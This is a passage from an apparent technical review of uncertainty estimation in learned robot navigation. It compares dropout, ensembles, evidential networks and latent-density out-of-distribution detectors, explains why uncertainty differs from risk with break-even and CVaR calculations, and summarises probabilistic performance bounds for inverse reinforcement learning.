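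Dropout can make a robot appear most certain about terrain it has never seen. In the small model from the village experiment, maximum entropy IRL learned weights of 0.567 for asphalt, −0.304 for grass and 0 for mud, the only terrain the robot had never seen. Suppose dropout switches off each terrain feature half of the time and doubles it otherwise, which keeps the average unchanged. An asphalt cell then scores either 0 or 1.134, with a standard deviation of 0.567. For grass the standard deviation is 0.304. Mud always scores 0, so its standard deviation is 0.

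This example is deliberately crude, since dropout is meant for networks in which many units respond to each input. But it shows that the spread can depend on the size of the weights and the dropout rate instead of the amount of evidence. More driving with the same proportions of asphalt and grass would leave all three standard deviations unchanged. According to *EVORA*, ensembles typically outperform dropout in off-road navigation.

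### Why disagreement is not a posterior

An ensemble contains only the reward models that training happened to produce, whereas a posterior also includes others that explain the driving almost as well.

Sixteen copies of linear maximum entropy IRL trained on one drive of 18 asphalt cells and 2 grass cells would all learn the same difference between the asphalt and grass weights. Training them on a thousand such drives would give the same difference, because the average feature counts would be the same. The ensemble would show no disagreement about asphalt and grass in either case, although the posterior would be much wider after one drive than after a thousand.

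Each copy would keep its starting value for mud. If those values had a standard deviation of 0.01, the ensemble's spread for mud would still be 0.01 after training, while the posterior in the worked example has a standard deviation of 1.12. Drawing the starting values from the prior would give the right spread for mud but still none for the difference between asphalt and grass.

This may explain why the linear ensembles in the 2023 study by Triest and colleagues barely changed with CVaR. They note that maximum entropy IRL should in theory produce one set of weights for a given dataset, but can reach meaningfully different solutions in practice, especially with neural networks. They did not test why their linear costmaps barely changed, so this explanation is an inference. Their plots also use a separate colour scale for each level of CVaR, so they would not show a rise in cost that affected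 all terrain equally.

The plain linear ensemble reproduced the human driver's paths about as well as the two versions with neural networks, so a better fit does not explain why the linear functions agreed. Triest and colleagues found that the distance between the planned path and the driver's path averaged 1.85 for the linear ensemble, and 1.79 and 1.97 for the other two. Ensembles that reproduce familiar driving about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how much their members disagree. An engineer who checks only how well they reproduce the driving cannot tell which ensemble gives the better warning.

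The amount of disagreement also depends partly on how the ensemble is designed. *RewardUQ* (2026), which studies reward models for language models, uses an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared one. The training objective keeps each small network close to its random starting weights to preserve diversity. Keeping them closer to those weights should leave more disagreement, even if the training data stays the same.

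*RewardUQ* also warns that rewards learned from comparisons have an arbitrary zero point. If one network scores asphalt at 1 and grass at −1, and another scores them at 11 and 9, the two agree on every comparison. Their scores for asphalt still have a standard deviation of 5, which a planner could mistake for uncertainty about asphalt.

Some design choices remove the disagreement between ensemble members that a robot needs to notice unfamiliar terrain. Triest and colleagues mention an earlier method for highway driving that pushes the cost of unvisited states towards zero to remove artefacts from the costmap. The members of an ensemble trained this way would probably all assign unknown terrain a cost near zero.

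### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning tries to estimate both kinds of uncertainty by running a single network once. The network outputs a distribution over possible sets of probabilities instead of a single set.

Suppose a network predicts whether traction will be low, medium or high by outputting three positive numbers, which define a Dirichlet distribution. Each number divided by the total gives the expected probability of that level, and the total represents the amount of evidence. The outputs (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each level a probability of one third, but the first indicates almost no evidence, while the second indicates strong evidence that traction on this surface varies. The total should be low on new terrain.

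However, the training data contains measurements of traction but no correct value for the amount of evidence. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises proofs that evidential training losses reach their minimum when the distribution shrinks to a single set of probabilities. Such a loss averages the prediction error over every set in the distribution. This average cannot be lower than the error of the best set, so the network can always reduce the loss by concentrating the distribution on that set, however little data it has.

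Engineers often add a term that favours spread, but then the width depends on how strongly they weight that term. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that the epistemic uncertainty from existing methods is unreliable, in part because it does not vanish even with infinite data. This is compatible with the proofs about shrinking to a point, since both problems can arise when the training objective, instead of the amount of data, determines the width.

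Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) add in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that these measures are only relative. Totals of 30 for mud and 300 for asphalt may correctly indicate that mud is less familiar, but the 30 does not mean that the robot has the equivalent of 30 observations of mud.

A low evidence total can also be hard to correct. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training signal vanishes where the network outputs zero evidence, so the network cannot learn from the examples it needs most. A robot that correctly reports no evidence about mud might then fail to learn from new recordings of mud.

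Evidential networks can still be useful. Shen and colleagues accept that these networks sometimes work well on downstream tasks despite poor uncertainty estimates, and *SEVI* (2026) found that evidential uncertainty fell as the training data covered more of a region where the robot tended to fail. The paper on clicks cites advice to treat the method as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, which is probably the right way to treat it in robots too. Engineers would have to test the proxy on terrain they held out of training.

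### Density of latent features

A network's latent features are the numbers in one of its intermediate layers. A density model can learn where the latent features of the training data lie and flag an input as unfamiliar if its features fall where there was little training data. This measures resemblance to the training data directly, without comparing the predictions of several networks.

*EVORA* applied this idea to off-road robots in 2023. Its network receives the height of the ground and a terrain label for each cell, and predicts a distribution of traction. A second network, called a normalising flow, learns a chain of reversible transformations that turns the irregular cloud of training features into a simple bell-shaped one. To find the density of new features, the flow transforms them, looks up the density in the simple distribution and corrects for how much the transformations stretched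 or compressed the space. The system then computes a confidence score:

g = (density − lowest training density) / (highest training density − lowest training density)

Terrain with a score below a chosen threshold counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). At a threshold of 0, the robot avoids only terrain with a lower density than anything in the training data. At a higher threshold, it also avoids some terrain that it rarely saw in training. The planner can either assume that the robot would have no traction on OOD terrain or add a large penalty for entering it.

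*EVORA* also multiplies the density by a fixed number to obtain the evidence for a Dirichlet distribution, so it is an evidential method too. That number is somewhat arbitrary, but the rule for avoiding OOD terrain only compares a new density with the densities from training, so the number doesn't affect it.

The researchers first tested detection on artificial terrain with heights and slopes absent from training. They trained the traction predictor and the density model together, with a loss that accounted for uncertainty. A randomly chosen unfamiliar cell had a lower density than a randomly chosen familiar one 83% of the time. When they trained the two separately with an ordinary loss, the figure was 67%.

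They then simulated driving with data from two real forests. The robot learned traction in one forest and drove in the other, between two pairs of start and goal points chosen for their especially challenging terrain. They ran each pair ten times at every threshold. Avoiding out-of-distribution terrain raised the success rate by up to 30%, and at a threshold of 0.75 the success rate was close to 100%. The robot took longer to reach the goal at higher thresholds. Adding a penalty for this terrain succeeded about as often as assuming it had zero traction, but produced faster routes because the planner found a solution more easily.

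In the hardware test, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot learned from five minutes of walking and then encountered much taller vegetation. With a threshold of 0, it completed three round trips without human intervention. Without the rule, it got stuck more often, and people had to steer it to a place from which it could plan a route. The result is encouraging, but three round trips is a small sample. The researchers attribute the difficulties partly to incomplete maps and noisy traction, so the test does not show how dangerous the tall vegetation was.

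A density test fails if new terrain has the same latent features as familiar terrain. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse. For example, if the greenness classifier's only latent feature is whether the ground is green, asphalt and mud both get the value "not green". A density model fitted to many examples of asphalt will then give mud high confidence, even if the training data contained no mud.

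*The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) explains why this happens. A network trained to separate classes benefits from ignoring details irrelevant to that task. If it is trained only to distinguish asphalt from grass, it can discard wetness and texture, the details that would identify mud. A network that performs better on its training task may therefore be worse at signaling unfamiliar terrain.

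One remedy is to constrain training so that different inputs keep different features. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped without such a constraint but not with it. However, *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* warns that these constraints may tune the uncertainty estimate to detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and it remains unclear whether they also improve epistemic uncertainty close to the training data. A field robot needs good estimates in both cases, since it may encounter small changes, such as slightly wetter soil, much more often than entirely new terrain, such as lava.

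*EVORA* can also lose information before it computes its latent features, because its classifier sorts terrain into 24 categories. If it labels flat mud as dirt, the traction predictor receives the same input as for flat dirt, and no density test on the later features can recover the difference. *EVORA* acknowledges that the system may fail if changes in light or season make the surroundings look too different from training, and says that uncertainty in perception needs separate treatment.

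### Uncertainty that depends on speed

Terrain can be familiar at one speed and unfamiliar at another. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, published in May 2026, therefore includes the commanded velocity in its uncertainty estimate. Its network predicts where the four feet of a Unitree Go1 will land from the commanded velocity and 102 height measurements of the ground in front of the robot.

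The method runs three networks 20 times each with dropout, which gives 60 predictions per input. The variance of these predictions becomes a penalty around each expected foothold. The training loss penalises the networks when their squared error exceeds this variance, and it favours a strong correlation between uncertainty and error. However, the training data came only from flat ground at constant velocity. The loss can enforce the relationship under those conditions, but whether it also holds on steps and ramps depends on how the networks extrapolate.

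To test this, the researchers marked the most uncertain stretches of each path as out of distribution and compared the foothold errors inside and outside them. They marked as many stretches as there were terrain changes, a number that a robot in the field would not know. On simulated wavy, stepped and spiked ground, the errors were larger inside the marked stretches in all nine runs. On real raised platforms and a ramp, they were larger in only three of nine. The results there were still better than with a measure based on roughness alone, but uncertainty predicted error less reliably than in simulation.

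The researchers also ran ten simulated planning experiments, comparing the robot's predicted stability at the expected footholds with its stability at the actual footholds. The average error was 37% lower with the uncertainty costmap than with a costmap that only marked obstacles above a fixed height. The reduction is about 22% without one run that had a far larger error than the others. The uncertainty costmap had the lower error in all ten runs. However, this error measures how well the planner can predict stability, and the robot may not fall less often on a more predictable route.

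### Robots built on internet-scale models

Many newer robots use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text, images and video, then adapted to particular tasks. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider ensembles of such large models computationally infeasible. They also point out that robot developers rarely have access to the original model's training data, and that it is unclear what "out of distribution" means when that data is drawn from the internet.

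Pictures of mud are common online, so such a model may recognise mud easily. But the robot may never have driven on mud or been shown whether to avoid it. A single test for unfamiliar inputs could miss these gaps because the image is familiar. It could also stop the robot for a harmless novelty, such as an unusual sign beside the road. Sinha and colleagues therefore want uncertainty estimates that are relevant to the robot's task.

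*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds a small component to a single trained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method compares the current observation only with the robot's own training demonstrations. Mud would therefore count as unfamiliar if the demonstrations did not include it, even if the original model was trained on thousands of photographs of mud. But the comparison uses the policy's internal features, so feature collapse could still make mud look like something from the demonstrations.

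Reward models built on foundation models have a similar problem with missing information. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. One set of tests paired two camera views, only one of which showed whether the robot had completed its task. None of the evaluators signalled when that view was missing. The best ones still ranked complete attempts well enough to select good examples for training, but such rankings are of limited use to a field robot that has to decide whether wet leaves are covering a ditch.

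Some recent reward models provide a measure of confidence. *RARM* (2026) compares a robot's progress on a manipulation task with one successful demonstration and withholds the reward if the match is poor. This method requires no separate uncertainty model, but its similarity score is not a calibrated probability. To calibrate it, researchers would have to check how often the reward is correct at each level of similarity, including on unfamiliar scenes.

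*VLAConf* (2026) reports calibrated confidence derived from the internal features of a vision-language-action policy. This confidence is the estimated probability that the robot will complete its task, not a measure of how desirable the outcome is. A robot could be 95% confident that it can cross a flower bed, and be right, without any information about whether its owner wants it to drive there.

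## When is uncertainty a poor guide to danger?

Uncertainty describes how little a robot knows about a surface. Risk describes how likely the surface is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. A robot may know nothing about a surface that is perfectly safe, and it may know a dangerous one very well. Terrain can therefore fall into any of four groups:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Dry asphalt, which the driver used on every run | A boggy ditch, which the driver steered around on every run |
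| Unknown | Fresh wood chips on a firm path | A thin dry crust over deep mud |

A robot that avoids terrain only when it is uncertain makes the right choice on the asphalt and the crust, but it detours unnecessarily around the wood chips. It gets no warning about the ditch, because the reward model learned the ditch's value from the demonstrations and is confident about it. The robot has to rely on the expected reward to avoid the ditch.

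If neither the wood chips nor the crust appeared in training and the engineer gave both the same prior, their posteriors equal that prior, so any rule that uses only the posterior treats them alike.

### False alarms

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their risk-averse robot avoids not only bad things like lava but also potentially good things, "like a giant pot of gold". In the worked example, some candidate rewards would score an unfamiliar object at 1 and others at −2. A worst-case planner uses the −2 whether the object is gold or lava. Because the robot stays away, it never collects the evidence that could correct the score.

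The side-effect test in the Lavaland experiment could not distinguish a robot that recognised danger from one that refused everything new. Lava was the only new terrain, so both robots would have had the same score. The researchers reasoned that a conservative robot should avoid any kind of cell it has never seen. An experimenter could tell the two robots apart by adding a harmless new surface to the test maps and measuring how far each one drives to avoid it.

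Some surfaces in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* would suit such a test. The researchers took a model trained only on the laboratory floor and trained it further on recordings of a four-legged robot walking on artificial grass, textured foam and plain foam. All three surfaces were new to the model, but they were not equally hard to walk on. In a traversability map from the study, both foams scored lower than the floor, while artificial grass scored only slightly lower because it was more slippery. A robot that refused every new surface would have refused the grass too. The paper describes unfamiliarity and poor traversability as "related but distinct". Its map subtracts only 0.15 standard deviations from each predicted property, so the prediction affects the score more than the uncertainty does, unless the uncertainty is very large.

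Many false alarms come from features that have nothing to do with safety. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls a detector that looks for novelty in every feature "overly pessimistic", because it has no information about which features matter to the task or to safety. Suppose a robot monitors 20 features, only two of which affect grip, and each has an independent 5% chance of an unusual value in any new place. An alarm that responds to all 20 will go off in about 64% of new places, while one that responds only to the two relevant features will go off in about 10%. In about 85% of the broader detector's alarms, both relevant features would have normal values.

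*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that roboticists should consider how well the whole robot can operate in unfamiliar conditions, instead of examining a learned model in isolation. For example, confetti on a road might confuse a camera-based terrain classifier, but the robot can still cross if its lidar shows flat ground and its wheels grip.

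*RoboMD* (2024), a study of failures in robotic tasks, reports that novelty can be a poor predictor of failure. It gives three pairs of detection rates for each of two image networks. One network flagged 60% of failures and 66% of successes in the first pair, 10% and 16% in the second, and 47% and 49% in the third. For the other network, the pairs were 39% and 26%, 7% and 8%, and 8% and 13%. An alarm is evidence of failure only if it is more common when the robot fails than when it succeeds, which was true in only one of the six pairs. According to *RoboMD*, detectors of unfamiliar inputs are not enough on their own because many unfamiliar inputs cause no failure and many failures happen on inputs that resemble the training data.

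### Hazards the robot already knows

In the three-terrain example, the weights for asphalt and grass were always equally uncertain, so a planner that used only the spread would not prefer asphalt to grass. The spread for grass also shrank as evidence against grass accumulated, so a warning based on spread would have become weaker.

A robot can also have low epistemic uncertainty about terrain that causes harm only some of the time. After sliding on 100 of 1,000 runs over a wet slope, it has almost no uncertainty left about the chance of sliding, but it will still slide on about one run in ten.

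A robot may also confidently measure the wrong property. *ProTrav* uses lidar measurements of the ground's shape to estimate how hard it is to cross, and the uncertainty it calculates is about the ground's height. In one outdoor trial, the researchers mistakenly started the robot too close to a mound of loose soil. The planner chose to drive up the mound because the slope there looked better than the route along its side. A human supervisor stopped the trial because loose soil gives limited grip. A denser lidar scan would have reduced the uncertainty about height but given no information about grip.

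For such hazards, the robot needs a good estimate of the harm, and the planner has to use it. A threshold on uncertainty alone would let the robot onto the wet slope and possibly up the mound.

### When a detour is worth its cost

Suppose damage to the robot would cost 100 units and a detour costs 5, while crossing without harm costs nothing. If p is the probability of harm, the expected loss from crossing is 100p. The robot should take the detour when

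100p > 5, which means p > 5%

If the robot has no other information about a new surface, p is the share of new surfaces that turn out to be harmful in that setting. Most surfaces that a delivery robot has never seen in a city park, such as wood chips, painted lines or fallen blossom, will do it no harm. In a marsh, many of them might. With invented rates of 2% for the park and 30% for the marsh, the expected losses over a hundred encounters are:

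| Setting | Always cross | Always take the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Park, 2% of new surfaces harmful | 200 | 500 |
| Marsh, 30% of new surfaces harmful | 3,000 | 500 |

A robot trained on asphalt drives would be equally uncertain about the reward for crossing a new surface in a park and in a marsh, even though it should cross in the park and take the detour in the marsh.

Even when the probability of harm differs between two surfaces, the spread may be the same. If a surface is worth −100 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is

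100 × √(p × (1 − p))

Suppose a robot can take a detour or cross a surface where it loses 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The standard deviation of the loss is 14 whether p is 2% or 98%, and the entropy is also the same, so a planner cannot use either measure to tell the two surfaces apart. It can use the expected loss, which is 2 on the first surface, too little to justify the detour, and 98 on the second.

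The prior contains an assumption about how common harm is, whether or not the engineer intended one. A uniform prior over the values −2, −1, 0 and 1 gives the worst value a probability of 25%. If that value stands for serious damage, the robot behaves as if one in four new surfaces would cause it, in the park as well as in the marsh. An engineer could replace the 25% with a measured rate, but measuring it takes experience with many new surfaces. Even if none caused harm, an operator would need 59 independent examples to rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. If the robot has to cross the surfaces to collect those examples, it is exposed to the danger it was supposed to avoid.

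With the right probabilities and costs, a planner that maximises expected reward already follows the break-even rule. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes the planner more cautious than that. If it averages the worst fraction q of outcomes, and p is no larger than q, crossing has a CVaR loss of 100p/q. The planner then takes the detour when

p > q × 5%

If the planner uses only the worst tenth of outcomes, the break-even probability is 0.5% instead of 5%. In the park, it would put the loss from crossing at 20 instead of 2 and always take the detour. A planner that maximised expected reward would make the same choices if the penalty for damage were 1,000 instead of 100. An operator may well want that much caution, but it is easier to discuss whether damage is really ten times as bad than whether the planner should use the worst tenth or the worst fifth of outcomes.

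### Expensive detours and missing ones

The break-even probability rises with the cost of the detour. The following table keeps the cost of damage at 100:

| Cost of the detour | Expected loss | CVaR, worst half | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 60 | 60% | 30% | 6% |

If the detour costs 100 or more, it is never worthwhile under any of these rules, because the damage cannot cost more than that.

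A detour can also be dangerous. Suppose a detour has a certain loss of 5 and a 3% chance of causing the same damage, which is a loss of 100. Its expected loss is 8, so the robot should take it only if the chance of that damage on the direct route is above 8%. A planner that penalises unfamiliar ground but treats every familiar route as safe will take too many detours.

In *PIETRA*, Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024) compared avoiding unfamiliar terrain with estimating how the robot would cope with it. Several of them had worked on *EVORA*, the system that keeps robots off terrain unlike its training data, and had since concluded that always avoiding such terrain "can be overly conservative". On familiar ground, their new system relies on a neural network trained on the robot's own driving. As the terrain becomes less familiar, it gives more weight to a simple physics model, which predicts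 less traction on steeper slopes and in taller vegetation and estimates the robot's tilt from the height of the ground under its wheels. The physics model estimates how badly a crossing might go, which a measure of novelty does not.

The researchers trained the network on ten minutes of driving a small radio-controlled car over flat concrete and turf. They then put tall artificial bushes and a skateboard ramp in its way, in an indoor arena measuring 9.6 by 8 metres. Each method had 20 runs:

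| Method | Failures | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| *EVORA*, avoiding unfamiliar terrain | 3 | Left the arena |
| Physics model only | 4 | Left the arena (2), tilted too far sideways (2) |
| *PIETRA*, using physics on unfamiliar terrain | 1 | Tilted too far sideways |

*EVORA* failed because it often took wide turns to avoid the bushes and the ramp, which made the car more likely to miss the goal and leave the arena. *PIETRA* drove through the bushes when they were short, used the ramp when they were tall, and reached the goal fastest. There were too few failures to rank the methods with confidence. If *EVORA* and *PIETRA* were equally reliable, four failures would split three to one or more unevenly about 60% of the time.

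Cai and colleagues also tested *PIETRA* in a simulation on rocky ground, with and without a rule that made it avoid unfamiliar terrain, which gives a cleaner comparison. Without the rule, *PIETRA* had the highest success rate and the shortest time to the goal of all the methods tested. The rule made it more conservative, though it still did better than *EVORA*.

Avoiding terrain can leave a robot with no route to its goal. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports a field trial in which a planner that judged terrain by its shape classified the grass and bushes around a log as impassable and found no way to the goal. In another trial, the planner was so cautious that it got stuck. Its caution came from a mistaken estimate, not from uncertainty, but a planner that treated unfamiliar vegetation as impassable would have the same problem.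 A learned system called WayFASTER made the opposite mistakes, treating the log as passable and later driving into a dead end because it had not detected rocks under the leaves.

If there is no familiar route, the robot has to choose between crossing and stopping. Stopping also has an expected cost, H, so the robot should cross when

100p < H

Suppose losing the robot counts as a loss of 100, and the unfamiliar ground ahead has a 25% chance of destroying it, so continuing has an expected loss of 25. On a dry footpath, stopping might mean a loss of 10 for the delay and for someone to fetch the robot, so it should stop. On a tidal flat with the water rising, the robot might have a 60% chance of being lost if it stays. Stopping there has an expected loss of 60, so the robot should keep going. Stopping on a railway crossing or in a traffic lane could also endanger other people, which would make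 the expected loss from stopping even higher.

A worst-case planner can mistake a dangerous option for a safe one if it measures rewards relative to the robot's starting state. This baseline, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, makes an uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. When the tide is rising around the robot, staying put can be the most dangerous option. If the reward depends only on terrain type, it does not account for the tide, and the planner will treat staying put as safe.

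### Predicted harm, uncertainty or both

*SEVI* compares three triggers for changing a robot's course: predicted harm, uncertainty, and either of the two. It tests them on robot arms, using a learned safety critic that predicts safety violations rather than the value of terrain.

The arm learns a task by trial and error. Before each movement, the critic estimates the probability that the movement will lead to a safety violation, giving less weight to violations further in the future. The paper calls this estimate "risk", although it doesn't include how severe the violation would be. The critic is an evidential network, so it also estimates its epistemic uncertainty. If either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, a separate program takes over and moves the arm away from danger, using behaviour learned from human demonstrations.

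The researchers used two simulated tasks, pulling the middle block out of a stack of three and carrying a nut to a peg. In a third task, a real arm inserted a USB connector. They trained each method five times on each simulated task and tested it on 20 attempts after each training run. On the real arm, they trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested it on 50 attempts after each session. They counted unsafe events throughout training.

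Acting on either signal led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than acting on predicted harm alone, and 31.1% fewer than acting on uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone was therefore the worst of the three. The next table adds up the average number of unsafe events per training run on each task. The total for uncertainty alone follows from the reported percentage, and the first row is the same learning system without any safety intervention:

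| Signal that triggers the intervention | Unsafe events, three tasks together | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 776 | – |
| Uncertainty only | about 695 | 10% |
| Predicted harm only | 626 | 19% |
| Either one | 479 | 38% |

Uncertainty was still useful. Adding it to predicted harm prevented another 147 unsafe events, more than uncertainty prevented alone, which suggests that the two signals detected different problems. Compared with predicted harm alone, using both reduced unsafe events by 53.1% on the USB task, from 32 to 15, but by only 13.9% on the nut task. The totals mostly reflect the simulations, because the real arm accounts for only 15 of the 479 events in the last row.

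The experiment gave predicted harm an advantage it would not have on new terrain. The researchers used recorded failures to train the critic, and they set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. A robot that has never seen lava or anything like it has no failures from which to predict harm. The results therefore show the value of an informed estimate of harm, but not how a robot should rank the two signals without one.

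Even with both signals, the critic missed many failures under unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers added distracting objects and changed the cable layout in the USB task, the critic detected 57% of unsafe trajectories, down from 82% under familiar conditions. On the shifted nut task, it detected 48%. It raised few false alarms on the shifted USB task, correctly passing 91% of safe trajectories.

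Without uncertainty, the critic detected 54% of the unsafe trajectories on the shifted USB task and wrongly flagged 36% of the safe ones. With uncertainty as a second trigger, it wrongly flagged only 9%. If everything else had stayed the same, a second trigger could only have added alarms, so it can't explain this drop. The two versions probably also differed in some other respect, such as their thresholds, and part of the advantage credited to uncertainty may come from that difference.

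The detection rates also show why an operator needs to know how common harm is. Suppose a terrain detector had the same rates as the critic on the shifted USB task, so that it flagged 57% of harmful surfaces and 9% of harmless ones. The chance that a surface is harmful would then be:

| Share of surfaces that are harmful | After an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 41% | 5% |
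| 50% | 86% | 32% |

If the break-even point for a detour is a 5% chance of harm, an alarm barely justifies a detour when 1% of surfaces are harmful. When half are harmful, the robot should take the detour even without an alarm.

### When it makes sense to treat the unknown as dangerous

Treating uncertainty as risk is easiest to defend when the damage is irreversible, detours are a minor loss and nobody has data on harm. Nobody can repair a rover that breaks down on another planet, and the operators lose everything it would have done afterwards. If that loss counts as 10,000 and a detour as 5, the detour is worthwhile whenever the probability of losing the rover is above 0.05%. The operators don't need to know whether 2% or 30% of new surfaces are harmful, because both figures are far above that threshold. False alarms will be common, but the detours they cause will together be a smaller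 loss than the rare disaster.

Another argument is that learned models are often too optimistic about places missing from their training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, illustrate this with a simulated car. They trained a model to predict what the car's camera would show after each movement, using drives that never entered a forbidden area. For movements into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat driving in as safe. Seo and colleagues therefore treat any movement as a failure if an ensemble's predictions of its result differ too much.

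In one test with the car, their system correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, although its 1,000 training drives included no failures. The test favoured the method because the forbidden area was also the area missing from the training data, so novelty and harm coincided, as they did in Lavaland. The result also depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers made the system less cautious by raising the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of unsafe states.

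They also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to remove the middle block from a stack, with 1,000 different starting positions:

| Safety filter | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty only | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 28% |

Unlike in *SEVI*, uncertainty alone did slightly better here than known failures alone, probably because the researchers trained the uncertainty-only version solely on successful attempts, so every failure was unfamiliar to it. A robot with no recorded harm has no known hazards for the uncertainty signal to miss. But the filters with the lowest failure rates also learned from recorded failures, so an operator who has such data should use it.

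The last two rows show the downside of extra caution. The cruder measure did not separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, so the filter also intervened when an outcome was merely variable. This reduced failures by two percentage points but increased unfinished attempts by 20, which is worthwhile only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished attempt. That might be true for a robot arm that handles explosives, but it probably isn't for one that packs groceries.

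On real terrain, the case for caution is strongest when the hazard itself causes the missing data. A lidar on a robot cannot see the ground hidden below the edge of a cliff, so the cliff leaves a gap in the map. The simulated cliff in *ProTrav* had such gaps. The researchers compared three penalties for uncertainty on two routes near the edge, with ten runs for each combination:

| Penalty for uncertainty | Falls, first route | Falls, second route |
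|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 |
| Moderate (80% confidence) | 2 | 8 |
| Strong (95% confidence) | 1 | 1 |

On the second route, the robot fell every time without the penalty but reached the goal in nine of ten runs with the strong penalty. The penalty made little difference on mountain terrain that the lidar could detect well, where the robot reached the goal in every run and tilted by similar amounts under all three settings.

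The same penalty would be less useful for the delivery robot in the park. In autumn, fallen leaves might cover all the paths, and if the robot had never seen leaves, every route would look unfamiliar. It would then have to take long detours or stop, even if the ground underneath was as firm as in summer.

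## What can be guaranteed, and on which assumptions?

Before sending a robot out, an operator may want to know how much worse its driving could be than the best possible driving. With a posterior over rewards, the operator can calculate a bound of the form "with 95% probability, the loss is at most L". The 95% comes from the posterior, so the bound is only as reliable as the prior, the set of candidate rewards and the human model on which the posterior is based.

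### A bound on the loss

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate such a bound for any policy, meaning any rule that gives the robot's action in every state. For a candidate reward R, the policy's loss is

loss(R) = value of the best policy under R − value of the robot's policy under R

Nobody knows the true reward, so the computer draws many candidates from the posterior, finds the best policy for each and calculates the loss. It then sorts the losses. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss is an estimate of the 95th percentile. Another 1,000 samples would give a slightly different estimate, so the method uses a loss slightly higher in the list, here the 961st, as the bound. This gives 95% confidence that the bound is no lower than the posterior's 95th percentile. The extra margin covers only sampling error,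 not errors in the posterior.

At the fork in the three-terrain example, the probability that asphalt is at least as good as grass is just over 95% after one demonstration. A robot that takes the asphalt loses nothing if that is true, so the 95% bound on its loss is 0. The 99% bound is 2, because grass might be better by one point per cell over two cells.

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grid worlds with eight kinds of terrain. The 95% bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials. It exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average after one demonstration and by 0.13 after nine. An older bound, which has to hold for every possible linear reward, exceeded the true loss by 143 after one demonstration and by 48 after nine. Since no policy in these worlds could lose more than 10, the older bound was useless there. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the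 new bound's result from one.

The new bound is tighter largely because it relies on stronger assumptions. It gives little weight to rewards that would make the demonstrations unlikely, which helps only if the model of the demonstrator is right. The test also favoured the new bound, because the true rewards came from the same uniform distribution used as the prior and the simulated demonstrator made no mistakes.

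The bound can also rank policies. On a simulated highway, Brown and Niekum compared a safe driver, a driver who ignored other cars and a driver who tried to hit them. After a single demonstration of safe driving, the 95% bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked the drivers correctly. A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe driver last because it gave the most weight to a harmless difference in lane choice. The safe driver preferred the right lane, while the demonstrator had changed lanes at random.

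### The best policy for a given posterior

Brown and colleagues use the posterior to find a policy rather than to evaluate one. They score policies by combining expected reward, weighted by λ, with conditional value at risk (CVaR). Their linear program finds a policy with the highest possible score for the sampled rewards and a chosen λ. Solving it for different values of λ traces the efficient frontier, the set of policies whose expected reward cannot rise without lowering CVaR.

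Suppose a robot has to cross one cell, either of unfamiliar mud or of gravel that it knows to be worth −1. With the uniform prior from the three-terrain example, mud has a mean of −0.50, and its worst half averages −1.50. Its score is

λ × (−0.50) + (1 − λ) × (−1.50) = λ − 1.50

Gravel scores −1 for every λ, so the program chooses mud if λ is above 0.5 and gravel if it is below. Both choices are on the frontier, and the operator still has to decide between them by setting λ.

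The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of the robot's motion. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* removes both requirements by improving the policy in small steps, but this can stop at a policy that is better than similar policies without being the best overall. Brown and colleagues also state that their method "does not guarantee safety". It protects against uncertainty in the posterior, so a hazard the posterior rules out has no effect on the result.

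### How many demonstrations are enough?

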